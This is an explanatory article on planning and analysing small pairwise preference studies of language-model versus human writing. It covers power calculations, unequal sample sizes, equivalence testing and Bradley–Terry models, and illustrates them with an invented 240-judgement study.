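# Statistical power and unequal sample sizes in small pairwise preference studies of language-model text

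## What a pairwise preference study measures

In a pairwise preference study, people read two texts side by side and choose the one they prefer. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a scientific basis in 1927. Researchers now use it to compare language models' writing with that of humans and other models, because automatic scores don't predict well which of two stories or explanations people would rather read. Public voting websites have collected more than a million such choices. Studies of literary or explanatory prose tend to be much smaller, and they often collect more choices for some comparisons than for others. How much those unequal counts limit what a small study can detect depends on the study's design and on why the counts differ.

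### How researchers build one

An author here is whoever or whatever produced a text, whether a human writer, a model, or one configuration of a model. All authors write to the same prompts, so differences in the assignment cannot cause a preference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three language models and 28 writers from American graduate programmes in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of a celebrated published writer (the target author). Humans and models received the same prompt, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a specification of the content. The researchers then paired each human excerpt with a model's excerpt in the style of the same target author.

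Identical prompts do not guarantee comparable texts. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) asked models for fact-checking articles of about 800 words. The models' articles averaged 335 words, while those by professional fact-checkers averaged 765. The researchers therefore used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 matched pairs. This removed length as an explanation for the preference, but it also limited the comparison to short professional articles, which may not be typical.

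Raters, the people judging the texts, choose blind, without being told who wrote which text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how authorship labels affect such choices. They had 556 people choose between passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and versions of the same exercises by the model GPT-4. Without labels, raters chose the model's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 47.8%, and with the labels swapped it rose to 61.5%. The 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels is more than twice the 5.3 points by which blind raters favoured the model over an even split.

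*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of this kind when 254 readers rated a short story shown with a human author's name, an AI's name or no author line. But Todasco and Cesare say their experiment could detect only medium-sized or larger effects, and rating one story is a different task from choosing between two. Blinding readers to authorship takes little effort, and the result then doesn't depend on whether author labels affect preferences.

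Researchers also randomise which text appears on the left and the order in which each rater sees the pairs, because readers might favour whatever they read last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second of two responses by 5.1%, although stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent found that the model in the first position won 49.94% of decisive votes on a French government-backed comparison site. This is weak evidence that position has little effect, since the released data are balanced by construction. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues shuffled the translations that professional translators scored side by side, and position made very little difference to the scores. Position effects in people therefore look small, and randomisation spreads any that remain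 evenly across authors.

What a choice measures depends on the question, so a reported "preference for AI text" is hard to interpret without knowing what readers were asked. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students judged which answer in each pair looked more like the work of a real user of the platform and which they would rather endorse. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked separately about writing quality and about faithfulness to the target author's style. When the models worked from the prompt alone, general readers favoured the models' excerpts on quality but showed no significant preference on style.

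### What "sample size" can mean

Four units in a pairwise preference study are easy to confuse. An author pair is two authors whose texts the study compares, such as a human writer and model A. A text pair is two particular texts shown side by side, and one author pair usually has many text pairs. A rater is a person, and a judgement is one rater's choice on one text pair. A paper can report any of the four as its sample size.

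Haverals and Martin had 556 raters each judge five of 30 text pairs, giving 2,780 judgements. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 expert readers and 516 general readers, who gave 10,920 judgements, half on quality and half on style. Their study used 150 text pairs for models working from the prompt and 90 for models with extra training on the target author's complete works. Those 90 pairs contain only 30 different AI excerpts, each matched with three human ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes an experiment with the same two conditions and the same kinds of reader, but gives N as 150 and 90 for each reader group because its analysis first reduces the judgements on each text pair to a majority vote.

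Confusing judgements with raters can change the meaning of a headline figure. Zhou and colleagues had 99 raters judge five text pairs each, for 495 judgements in all. In their introduction, they report that about 62% of participants preferred the models' articles. In the results section, they give the underlying count for clarity as 308 of 495 responses. The percentage is therefore a share of judgements, and we can't work out from it how many of the 99 raters leaned towards the models.

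The number of judgements is usually the largest of the possible measures of sample size, so using it makes the study look strongest. It is also the natural starting point for calculation, provided each judgement adds new information. Ten judgements from one person, or ten on one text pair, may add less information than ten from different people on different texts.

### An invented study of 240 judgements

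The running example is a small invented study. It compares text by three authors (a human writer, model A and model B), which gives three author pairs. Twenty-four raters make 10 judgements each, for a total of 240. Six raters are specialists with professional training in writing, and the other 18 are general readers.

| Author pair | General readers | Specialists | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
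| Human writer against model A | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Human writer against model B | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model A against model B | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 60 | 240 |

The study collected 240 judgements, but no single comparison uses all of them. A claim about the two models is based on 40, and a claim about what specialists think of the two models is based on 10. The 120 judgements in the top row could come from 120 text pairs read by one rater each or from 12 text pairs read by ten raters each, and the table would not show the difference.

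### From judgements to a test

Suppose that raters prefer the human writer's text to model A's in 72 of the 120 judgements. The human writer's win rate, the share of judgements in which raters prefer that author's text, is 60%. Under the null hypothesis of no preference, the true win rate is 50%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) defines the margin as δ = p − 0.5, where p is the true win rate. A true win rate of 60% therefore gives a margin of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Lee counts only decisive judgements, which exclude ties.

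The observed 60% is an estimate, and another 120 judgements would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a win rate, it is estimated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed win rate and n is the number of independent judgements. Here √(0.6 × 0.4/120) is about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 51% to 69%. If researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate.

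The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, if no preference existed. For 72 against 48 it is about 0.035, which is statistically significant by the conventional threshold of 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that no preference exists, it cannot be used to find the probability that this assumption is true, so a p-value of 0.035 does not mean there is a 96.5% chance that the human writer is the preferred author.

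Suppose that model A wins 24 of its 40 judgements against model B. The win rate is again 60%, but the p-value is about 0.27 and the interval runs from about 45% to 75%. These data are consistent with both no preference and a preference of nearly three to one, so it would be a mistake to report that readers find the two models equally good. Lee likewise argues that in human evaluation generally, failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because the study may have had too few judgements to detect it.

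Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when a preference of a stated size exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people has more than the usual minimum of 80% power to detect this preference. A study of 25 people has about 30% power, so it would miss this fairly large preference about 70% of the time.

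Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 25 people, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 18 to 7, or 72%. Every significant result in favour of system B would therefore overstate the true 65%. A striking win rate from a very small group of raters deserves suspicion, even when it is statistically significant.

### Why the counts come out unequal

The counts 120, 80 and 40 could differ for several reasons, and the reason matters more than the inequality itself. A win rate based on 40 judgements is less precise than one based on 120, but it is still unbiased if the decision to collect 40 was unrelated to which text raters would choose. The win rate becomes biased when the count depends on raters' choices or on something related to them.

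The least worrying reason for unequal sample sizes is that human text costs more than model text. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 for each of 150 human excerpts, or $11,250 in total, and put the cost of 100,000 words from a prompted model at $3. A team with a fixed budget will commission fewer human texts or use each one in several pairs. Either choice is harmless if the team makes it in advance and the human writer and the models still cover the same prompts. If the human writer completed only the easier prompts, the human-model comparisons would use a different set of prompts from the comparison between the models.

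Expert judgement is expensive too. The same researchers paid experts $75 to $100 for ten comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. Three experts and 19 or 21 general readers judged each text pair. Using a small expert group makes the estimate of expert opinion imprecise but does not bias it. Pooling the two groups is a problem because the result depends on each group's share of the judgements. If specialists in the invented study prefer the human writer 70% of the time and general readers are evenly split, the pooled win rate is 55%. With equal numbers of judgements from the two groups, it would be 60%, even with the same preferences. The invented study keeps specialists at a quarter of the judgements in every author pair. If they had judged only the human writer against model A, that author pair would differ from the others in its readers as well as its texts.

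In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had visitors compare language models trained by AI agents, and on the third of four days they added a reference model made by NVIDIA. A model added late collects fewer judgements, which is harmless in itself, but its raters may also differ from the earlier ones, or the same raters may have changed their standards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such changes in 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

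This is reassuring for win rates but much less so for verdicts such as "both are bad", which researchers should not compare across distant months. It also doesn't resolve the problem of having different raters. It is safest to keep collecting judgements on the old author pairs after the new model joins, so that the same people judge both the old and new pairs. In a related approach, Huang and colleagues used the NVIDIA model as the only model common to two rounds of voting.

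On public websites, the platform often decides which models are compared. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had submitted their own models to Chatbot Arena, found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it sampled models from OpenAI or Google at daily rates of up to 34%, ten times the maximum for providers such as the Allen Institute for AI. They recommend that the platform favour pairs with few votes or uncertain results. In *RSI Arena*, the organisers first drew pairs at random and later assigned more comparisons to models with close ratings.

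Favouring uncertain pairs is a sensible use of votes when the aim is a ranking, but it makes simple averages misleading. Zouhar and colleagues warn that a model that meets mostly strong opponents will lose more often than an equally good model with easier ones. This problem affects the win rate within one author pair less, but the way pairs are chosen can still affect it. Zilinskas and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes on the French site came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users had picked themselves. People who pick two models may already have a favourite and may recognise its style. A small study can also become biased if researchers keep adding judgements to an author pair until its p-value drops below 0.05, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive.

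Dropouts and exclusions call for the most caution because raters' reactions to the texts can affect how many judgements are counted. A rater who finds one model's stories tedious may quit, and the study then loses judgements that would have gone against that model. Todasco and Cesare excluded participants who could not recall the stated author of the story. This removed 27% of the readers who saw one of the two stories under a human name, compared with 12% of the other readers, and left 34 people in that group and 40 to 47 in each of the other five. Huang and colleagues checked, among other things, that each voter had had time to read both answers. They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, of which 1,003 were decisive. The reading-time rule is reasonable, but it could remove more votes from comparisons involving a long-winded model, because longer answers take longer to read.

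## How many comparisons one author pair needs

The number of judgements an author pair needs depends mainly on how strong the true preference is. If readers prefer one author 70% of the time, about 50 judgements will usually reveal it. If they prefer that author 55% of the time, it takes nearly 800. Both figures come from a formula that assumes every judgement is decisive and independent. Dependence between judgements raises the number needed, so these figures are minimums.

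### Deriving the formula

Let n be the number of judgements on one author pair. If readers had no preference, the standard error of the observed win rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

Now suppose that the true win rate is 50% plus a margin δ. If it sat exactly on the threshold for significance, about half of all studies would fall short of the threshold by chance, and power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

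δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 1/(2√n)

Solving for n gives the general formula:

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / 4δ²

For 80% power this comes to 1.96/δ². (The match with the 1.96 in the significance threshold is a coincidence.) For 90% power the second z-value is 1.28 instead of 0.84, and the formula becomes 2.63/δ², which Lee recommends for planning.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
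|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 50 | 66 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 88 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 197 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52.5% | 0.025 | 3,140 | 4,203 |

The formula uses the standard error for an even split at every win rate. The true standard error shrinks slightly as the win rate moves away from 50%, so the formula gives a few more judgements than necessary when the margin is large. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the *pwr vignette*, a guide to a power-calculation package for the programming language R, gives about 85 flips, compared with 88 in the table.

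Detecting half the margin over 50% takes four times as many judgements, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of judgements. A study that needs 197 judgements to detect a 60% win rate would need almost 600 more to detect 55%. Researchers should therefore decide in advance the smallest margin that would matter to them and plan for that one.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies about 731 judgements for 90% power. This works as a rough screen but is unreliable for setting a budget. With 50 judgements, the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. The study would need 263 judgements if the true win rate were 60%, but more than 6,500 if it were 52%. Using the smallest margin of interest avoids this problem, because that margin doesn't depend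 on the pilot's result.

A one-sided test, which looks for a preference in one direction only, needs about a fifth fewer judgements than a two-sided test. The smaller sample is justified only if the researchers would treat a strong preference in the other direction as no finding, which few people who compare human and model writing could honestly promise to do.

### What the invented study can detect

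Solving the same formula for δ gives a minimum detectable margin of 1.40/√n at 80% power. In the invented study, the 120 judgements on the human writer and model A are enough to detect a true win rate of about 63%. The detectable win rate rises to about 66% for the 80 judgements on the human writer and model B, and to about 72% for the 40 on the two models. A 72% win rate means readers choose one model's text more than twice as often as the other's, and 40 judgements will often be too few to detect a weaker preference.

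With 120 judgements, 72 wins (60%) is just enough to be statistically significant. But if the true win rate is 60%, the observed rate will fall below 60% in almost half of all studies. A team that chose a sample size just large enough for its expected win rate to be significant would therefore have roughly even odds of getting a significant result.

### Small counts need the exact test

The formula uses a smooth normal curve to approximate wins, which come in whole numbers. The resulting error is minor for 120 judgements but serious for 10. The exact binomial test avoids the approximation by adding up the probabilities of the possible counts. In the two-sided version described in *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistical software, a count is significant only if a result at least that extreme in the same direction would have a probability of 2.5% or less when there is no true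 preference.

With 10 judgements and no preference, the probability that a given author wins 9 or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. The probability of 8 or more is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, which is too high to count as significant, so only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant. If readers truly prefer one author 70% of the time, that author wins at least 9 with probability 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 15%, so the study would miss this strong preference about 85% of the time.

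The normal approximation would put the power at about 24%. The *pwr vignette* likewise lists 35% power for 10 flips of a coin that lands heads about 74% of the time, a "medium" effect, while an exact calculation gives 22%. With five judgements, the exact test cannot reach significance, since even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.0625.

The table below gives exact results for several of the counts in the invented study.

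| Judgements | Wins needed for significance | Power if the true win rate is 60% | Power if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 (90%) | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 13% | 42% |
| 30 | 21 (70%) | 18% | 59% |
| 40 | 27 (67.5%) | 21% | 70% |
| 80 | 50 (62.5%) | 37% | 94% |
| 120 | 72 (60%) | 54% | 99% |

The specialists in the invented study made 10 judgements on the two models. A significance test on so few judgements would have 80% power only if the specialists favoured one model about 92% of the time. Researchers can report how the judgements split, but testing them for significance is close to pointless.

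### Significant results from small studies exaggerate

With 40 judgements, a result needs at least 27 wins (67.5%) to be significant. Suppose the true win rate is 55%, a margin of 5 points over 50%. Any significant result in the right direction will then show a margin of at least 17.5 points, which is 3.5 times the true margin. On average, these results show a win rate of about 70%, a margin about four times the true one.

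Only about 7.5% of studies of this size would find a significant preference for the right author, and another 0.3% would find one for the wrong author. So roughly one significant result in 23 would favor the wrong author.

Statisticians call the overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error and the reversal a Type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014). The study had 6% power, its significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

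Significant results exaggerate the true difference less as power rises. Card and colleagues simulated a comparison of two models on a test of 500 questions, where one model was truly 2 points more accurate and the two agreed on 90% of the questions. Power was about 25%, and significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

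The significance threshold causes the exaggeration, so a reader who sees every result, significant or not, still gets a fair picture on average. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to shrink each estimate towards zero, more strongly when the data are noisier. How well this works depends on the analyst's prior assumption about how large effects usually are. A poor assumption can leave the exaggeration in place or add to it.

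An inflated first estimate often makes the next study too small. Suppose a team gets 27 wins out of 40 and plans a replication assuming a true win rate of 67.5%. The formula gives 65 judgements. If the true rate is 55%, a study of that size has about 12% power, so the replication will probably fail. Readers may then conclude that there was never a preference, when the replication was too small to detect it reliably.

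### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that a non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small or too noisy, but researchers often forget this. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

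A study can show that a win rate is close to 50%, though not exactly 50%, if the researchers first define "close". Suppose they choose the range between 45% and 55%. The usual equivalence test, TOST (two one-sided tests), uses one test to check whether the data rule out a true win rate of 45% or lower, and another to check whether they rule out 55% or higher. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the two authors are equivalent within 5 percentage points.

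Equivalently, one can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at its own end. The overall error rate stays at 5% because the true win rate cannot be both below 45% and above 55%.

The sample size follows from reasoning much like that for the ordinary test. If the true win rate is 50%, the estimate can stray too far in either direction, and both kinds of failure count against the study. For 80% power, each may happen only 10% of the time, so the z-value for power is 1.28 and not 0.84. The formula in the SAS manual then gives

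n ≈ 0.25 × ((1.64 + 1.28)/0.05)² ≈ 860

This is about 10% more than the 785 judgements needed to detect a 5-point margin. If the true win rate is 52%, it is only 3 points below the upper limit, and the number of judgements needed doubles to about 1,700.

With 120 judgements, the invented study's 90% interval extends 7.5 points on either side of the estimate, so even a 60–60 split could not establish equivalence within 5 points. The same is true of any study with fewer than about 270 judgements. Reporting the interval would still show readers which preferences remain possible.

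Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a result may be significant, equivalent, both or neither, as Lakens points out. Suppose one author wins 1,050 of 2,000 judgements. The win rate of 52.5% differs significantly from 50%, but its 90% interval runs from about 50.7% to 54.3%, which is inside the limits. Readers have a preference, but it is too small to matter by the researchers' own standard. With 24 wins out of 40, the result is neither significant nor equivalent, so the study is inconclusive.

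The result therefore depends on the limits, which researchers need to justify. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because 3 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for limits of 5 and 7 points, so readers can apply a different standard.

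*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a less clear-cut case, in which listeners rated audio on a 5-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference between two models ran from 0.002 to 0.229, just within the chosen limits of ±0.25. Limits of ±0.20 would not have shown equivalence. Almost all the evidence also favoured one of the models, so it is fair to call them "equivalent within a quarter of a point" but not "equal".

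Researchers who have no natural limit can follow Lakens's fallback suggestion and use the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. This rule is weak for small preference studies because 40 judgements would produce limits of about 27% and 73%, and few readers would accept a 70% win rate as equality.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and none stated in advance a numerical limit on the acceptable difference. Singh's remedy is sound, but the planning tables use a z-value of 0.84 where the calculation needs 1.28, so at a true difference of zero their sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

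In the same paper, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics questions, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. Win rates can hide disagreement in the same way. A 50% win rate could mean that readers find two authors hard to tell apart, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. An equivalence test on the win rate cannot distinguish these cases, however large the sample.

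### Power calculated after the study

When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power as if the observed win rate were the true one. For 24 wins out of 40, that rate is 60%, and the exact power is 21%. This low power does not show that the preference was real and the study was too small to confirm it.

Calculating power from the observed margin and the number of judgements adds nothing to the p-value, because, as Card and colleagues point out, power calculated this way is only a transformation of the p-value. A result at the 0.05 threshold always has a calculated power of about 50%, and less significant results have lower power. A non-significant study will therefore always look underpowered by this measure, even if it was very large and readers had no preference.

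The confidence interval, here about 45% to 75%, is more useful. Reporting the minimum detectable margin, as Lee recommends, is also legitimate, because it depends on the number of judgements and not on their outcomes. For the invented study, the statement would be "40 judgements, enough to detect a 72% win rate with 80% power".

A related calculation can help with planning. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) estimates how many questions a benchmark would need to detect the observed gap between two models, then divides the benchmark's actual number of questions by that figure. For one gap of 0.46 percentage points, the p-value was 0.049, but the benchmark had only about half the questions required for 80% power. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this ratio contains no information beyond the p-value. The ratio may show more clearly how many questions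 a follow-up would need, though that estimate is very unstable when the observed gap is close to zero.

### Choosing one text or scoring both

Researchers can have each rater score both texts and then analyse the difference between the scores, instead of asking for a choice. The sample size for 80% power is then about 7.85 × s²/d², where d is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences.

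In principle, scores are more informative than choices, because a choice doesn't record how much better the rater found the preferred text. If score differences follow a normal distribution and raters would always choose the text they score higher, a 55% win rate corresponds to an average difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting it takes about 500 pairs of scores, compared with 785 choices.

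Real raters may not meet that assumption, since one person's 7 can be another's 5 and the same person's standards can drift. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods on paintings, with five expert ratings per image. In at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality, experts agreed more when they chose than when they scored. Greater agreement could make up for the information lost by choosing instead of scoring, but the study did not measure power, and it is unclear whether its result extends to prose.

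Using scores does not make up for a small sample. Card and colleagues simulated rating studies using the variation they found in several large datasets. In their high-variance setting, which was typical of most of those datasets, the most common design of three raters and 100 items was underpowered unless the two models differed by at least a fifth of the scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale required at least 10 ratings for each of 100 items.

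Planning a study with scores also invites a particular mistake. If both texts' scores have the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the two scores is r, the variance of their difference is

s² = 2σ²(1 − r)

The factor of 2 accounts for the variance of both scores. The factor (1 − r) reduces the variance when raters who score one text highly also tend to score the other highly. Kotawala examines a shortcut in which researchers multiply the result of a sample-size formula for unpaired data by (1 − r). If that formula includes the variance of only one score, the shortcut omits the factor of 2 and gives half the required sample size. A study planned for 80% power would then have about 51%.

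Kotawala proves that the shortfall approaches one half as the gap between the models shrinks. In a worked example, two models answer 65% and 60% of the same questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 515. Across 40 real comparisons of models on public benchmarks, the median ratio of the shortcut's figure to the correct one was 0.50. These comparisons use right-or-wrong answers rather than human scores, but the variance is calculated the same way. Kotawala does not establish how often published studies make the mistake.

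Kotawala also lists R's pwr package among the tools that lead users into this mistake, but the package's documentation contradicts this. For a comparison of 55% with 50%, the *pwr vignette* reports 1,565 people per group, which already includes the factor of 2. An example in UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* follows the same convention. Multiplying the package's output by (1 − r) therefore gives roughly the right answer. Because conventions differ between tools, it is safest to estimate the standard deviation of the score differences directly from pilot data and use it in the formula for s.

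## What unequal counts across author pairs do to the results

In a study with several authors, some questions involve more than one author pair, such as whether the human writer does better against model A than against model B, or how the human writer does against models in general. Unequal counts make the answer to the first question less precise and can change the answer to the second.

### The difference between two win rates

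The variance of a difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances. Near 50%, a win rate from n judgements has a variance of about ¼ × 1/n, so the difference between two author pairs' win rates has a variance of roughly

¼ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For a fixed total number of judgements, precision is highest when the two counts are equal. An unequal split gives the same precision as 4n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) evenly split judgements. The table applies this formula to 200 judgements.

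| Split of 200 judgements | Evenly split judgements of equal value | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 200 | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 120 / 80 | 192 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| 150 / 50 | 150 | 8.2 points | 23 points |
| 160 / 40 | 128 | 8.8 points | 25 points |
| 180 / 20 | 72 | 11.8 points | 33 points |

Mild imbalance reduces precision only slightly. The invented study's 120/80 split between its two human-model pairs makes its 200 judgements as precise as 192 split equally, a loss of eight. A 180/20 split loses almost two thirds of the total. The equivalent number of equally split judgements can never exceed four times the smaller count. With 20 judgements on one author pair, the first 80 on the other bring that number to 64, and the next 100 add only 8.

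Even a study with equal counts needs about 785 judgements in total to detect a 10-point difference between two author pairs' win rates, about four times the 197 needed to detect a 10-point margin in one author pair.

An equal split of judgements between two author pairs is close to ideal when both win rates lie between about 30% and 70%, because the variance of a single judgement changes little in that range. If one author wins 90% of the time, that pair needs only about three judgements for every five on an evenly matched pair.

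### Two averages that answer different questions

Suppose the human writer wins 60% of the 120 judgements against model A and 40% of the 80 against model B. Pooling all 200 gives 72 + 32 = 104 wins, or 52%. Averaging the two win rates with equal weight gives 50%.

The pooled figure is the share of this study's judgements that went to the human writer. It is the right figure if the counts match a mix that matters outside the study, for example if an editor receives 60% of machine-written submissions from model A and 40% from model B. It is also the most precise estimate if the human writer's true win rate is the same against both models. The equal-weighted figure estimates the human writer's win rate against one of the two models picked at random. It is usually the better summary when the counts reflect budget or convenience, because a different budget would not change what it estimates.

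With 120 and 80 judgements, the choice between pooled and equal-weighted averages makes little difference, and both have a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 180 and 20, the same two win rates give a pooled figure of 58%, which differs significantly from 50% (p is about 0.03). The equal-weighted average is still 50%, with an interval from about 39% to 61%. The apparent preference for human writing comes entirely from collecting nine times as many judgements against the weaker model.

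The two separate win rates should come before either average, because the human writer beats one model and loses to the other. In the 120/80 study, the 20-point difference between those rates is significant (p is about 0.005).

### Borrowing strength through a third author

Judgements involving the human writer are also evidence of how the two models compare. If the human writer usually beats model A and usually loses to model B, then model B is probably the stronger model, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

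The Bradley–Terry model turns this reasoning into a calculation. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain, it gives each author i a single positive strength πᵢ. The probability that a rater prefers author i to author j is

πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

Strengths of 3 and 2 give the stronger author a win rate of 60%, and so do strengths of 30 and 20, because the win rate depends only on their ratio. That ratio is also the odds of winning, here 1.5 to 1, so odds multiply across comparisons. If model B beats the human writer at odds of 1.5 to 1, and the human writer beats model A at the same odds, model B should beat model A at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

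Software usually fits the model by maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. With those strengths, each author's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

The gain in precision is easiest to calculate when all three authors are equally strong. The logarithm of the odds, estimated from n judgements, then has a variance of 4/n. The indirect estimate for the two models adds two such logarithms, so its variance is 4/120 + 4/80 = 4/48. The route through the human writer is therefore worth 48 direct judgements. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, give the general formula for medical trials that compare different treatments with a common third one:

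n₁ × n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

Direct and indirect evidence add up, so the two models have the equivalent of 40 + 48 = 88 judgements.

| Author pair | Direct judgements | Indirect equivalent | Total | Detectable win rate, direct only | Detectable win rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer against model A | 120 | 27 | 147 | 63% | 62% |
| Human writer against model B | 80 | 30 | 110 | 66% | 63% |
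| Model A against model B | 40 | 48 | 88 | 72% | 65% |

The author pair with the fewest judgements gains the most. Its smallest detectable win rate falls from 72% to 65% with no new judgements on the two models.

An indirect route always gives less information than its smaller link would if it were a direct comparison. In Thorlund and Mills's example, trials compared low-dose nicotine patches with an inert control in 19,929 patients, and a combination treatment with the same control in 1,848. Together, these trials gave as much information as a direct comparison of the two treatments in 1,691 patients. Longer routes give even less. With two intermediate authors and 60 judgements on each of the three links, the 180 judgements give only as much information as 20 direct ones. Thorlund and Mills call such routes "weak links" and suggest that planners ignore them.

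The intermediate author should also be reasonably well matched with the others. If the human writer beat both models 90% of the time, most judgements would be easy to predict, and the indirect route in the invented study would provide as much information as about 17 judgements instead of 48.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes the same arithmetic as an electrical network. Authors are junctions, and each judgement is a wire between two of them. When the resistance between two authors is lower, the data determine their relative strength more precisely. The 40 direct judgements and the route through the human writer work like two wires in parallel, which is why their values are added together.

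### One strength may not explain every author pair

The extra precision depends on the assumption that one strength per author accounts for all the win rates. Three authors have three pairwise win rates but only two independent ratios of strengths, so the model cannot fit every possible set of results.

In the invented study, raters preferred the human writer to model A 60% of the time and model B to the human writer 60% of the time. In the earlier example, they also preferred model A to model B in 24 of 40 judgements, or 60%. These preferences form a cycle. The comparisons with the human writer imply that model B wins 69% of the time against model A, while the direct judgements put the figure at 40%. The fitted model estimates about 56%, between these two figures, so it ranks model B above model A even though raters who saw the two side by side more often chose model A.

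In real data from Chatbot Arena, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025, *UNICBE*) found 81 sets of three models whose win rates ran in a circle, after leaving out pairs with fewer than 50 comparisons. Some of these circles are probably due to chance, because a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more systematic failure in 1.8 million Arena votes. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across the data, the log-odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the models' strengths predicted, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one model generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For unrelated models,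 direct and indirect evidence agreed almost perfectly.

Bakshi and colleagues explain the effect with choice theory. People judge two near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently. The effect size for versions of one model is less certain than the others because it falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when the analysis keeps all ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction.

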